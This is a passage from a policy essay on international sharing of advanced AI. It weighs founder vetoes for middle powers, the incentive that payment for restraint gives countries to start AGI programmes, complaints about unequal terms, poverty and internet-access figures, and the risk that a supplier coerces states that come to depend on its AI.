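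Sharing is more likely to work with middle powers. Few could build the leading system alone, and many mainly want reliable access to AI and some say in how others use it. South Korea would be a founder under Forethought's plan, and any four founders could block a major decision. That shared veto would address South Korea's fear of another sudden cut-off better than a cheaper subscription would. It would not by itself protect South Korea from a hostile country's AI, so a military ally's help would still matter.

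Paying countries for restraint can also encourage them to start programmes. Forethought suggests that other democracies could pressure Washington by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", after the European company created partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners. The threat would be more believable from a country that already had a programme. Middle powers might therefore start one to get better terms, much as Ukraine could bargain with the warheads it had inherited. Fixing shares in advance by population, as Forethought proposes for part of its 10 per cent, would weaken this incentive.

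Many governments would also resent the unequal terms, as they do under the NPT. Belfield expects complaints from large buyers of chips such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He replies that export controls already limit who can buy chips, and that his treaty would give excluded countries a way to qualify. Forethought admits that the founding group it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would accept a smaller share of control. Bostrom notes that a purely American state project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population.

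### Reasons to share that do not depend on restraint

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues argue that AI could raise productivity and improve public services where they live. AI could also harm poorer countries by automating work they now do more cheaply than rich countries. Sharing income could help workers who lose their jobs, whether or not their governments want an AGI programme. Other countries would also gain if shared tools detected a new epidemic early or stopped a cyberattack from spreading.

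Markets may not spread the benefits of AI widely on their own, even though prices are falling and many models are free to download. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Free models reduce the cost of using AI but don't give people internet access.

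Opponents also fear that broad access would help criminals and hostile governments. Dennis and colleagues reply that suppliers can begin with internet infrastructure and narrow tools for health or farming, which are much less dangerous than the newest general models. These are also easier for donors to agree on because they cost less than sharing a large part of AI companies' profits.

The objection about coercion is harder to answer. A supplier could let a country's hospitals and schools come to depend on its AI and then threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design the schemes and suppliers to make enforceable commitments, but governments have few ways to enforce them against a powerful state. Cables and trained staff carry less of this risk because the supplier cannot withdraw them. Most of the poorest countries have no AGI programme to give up, so withholding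 such help until they promised not to build one would achieve almost no restraint.
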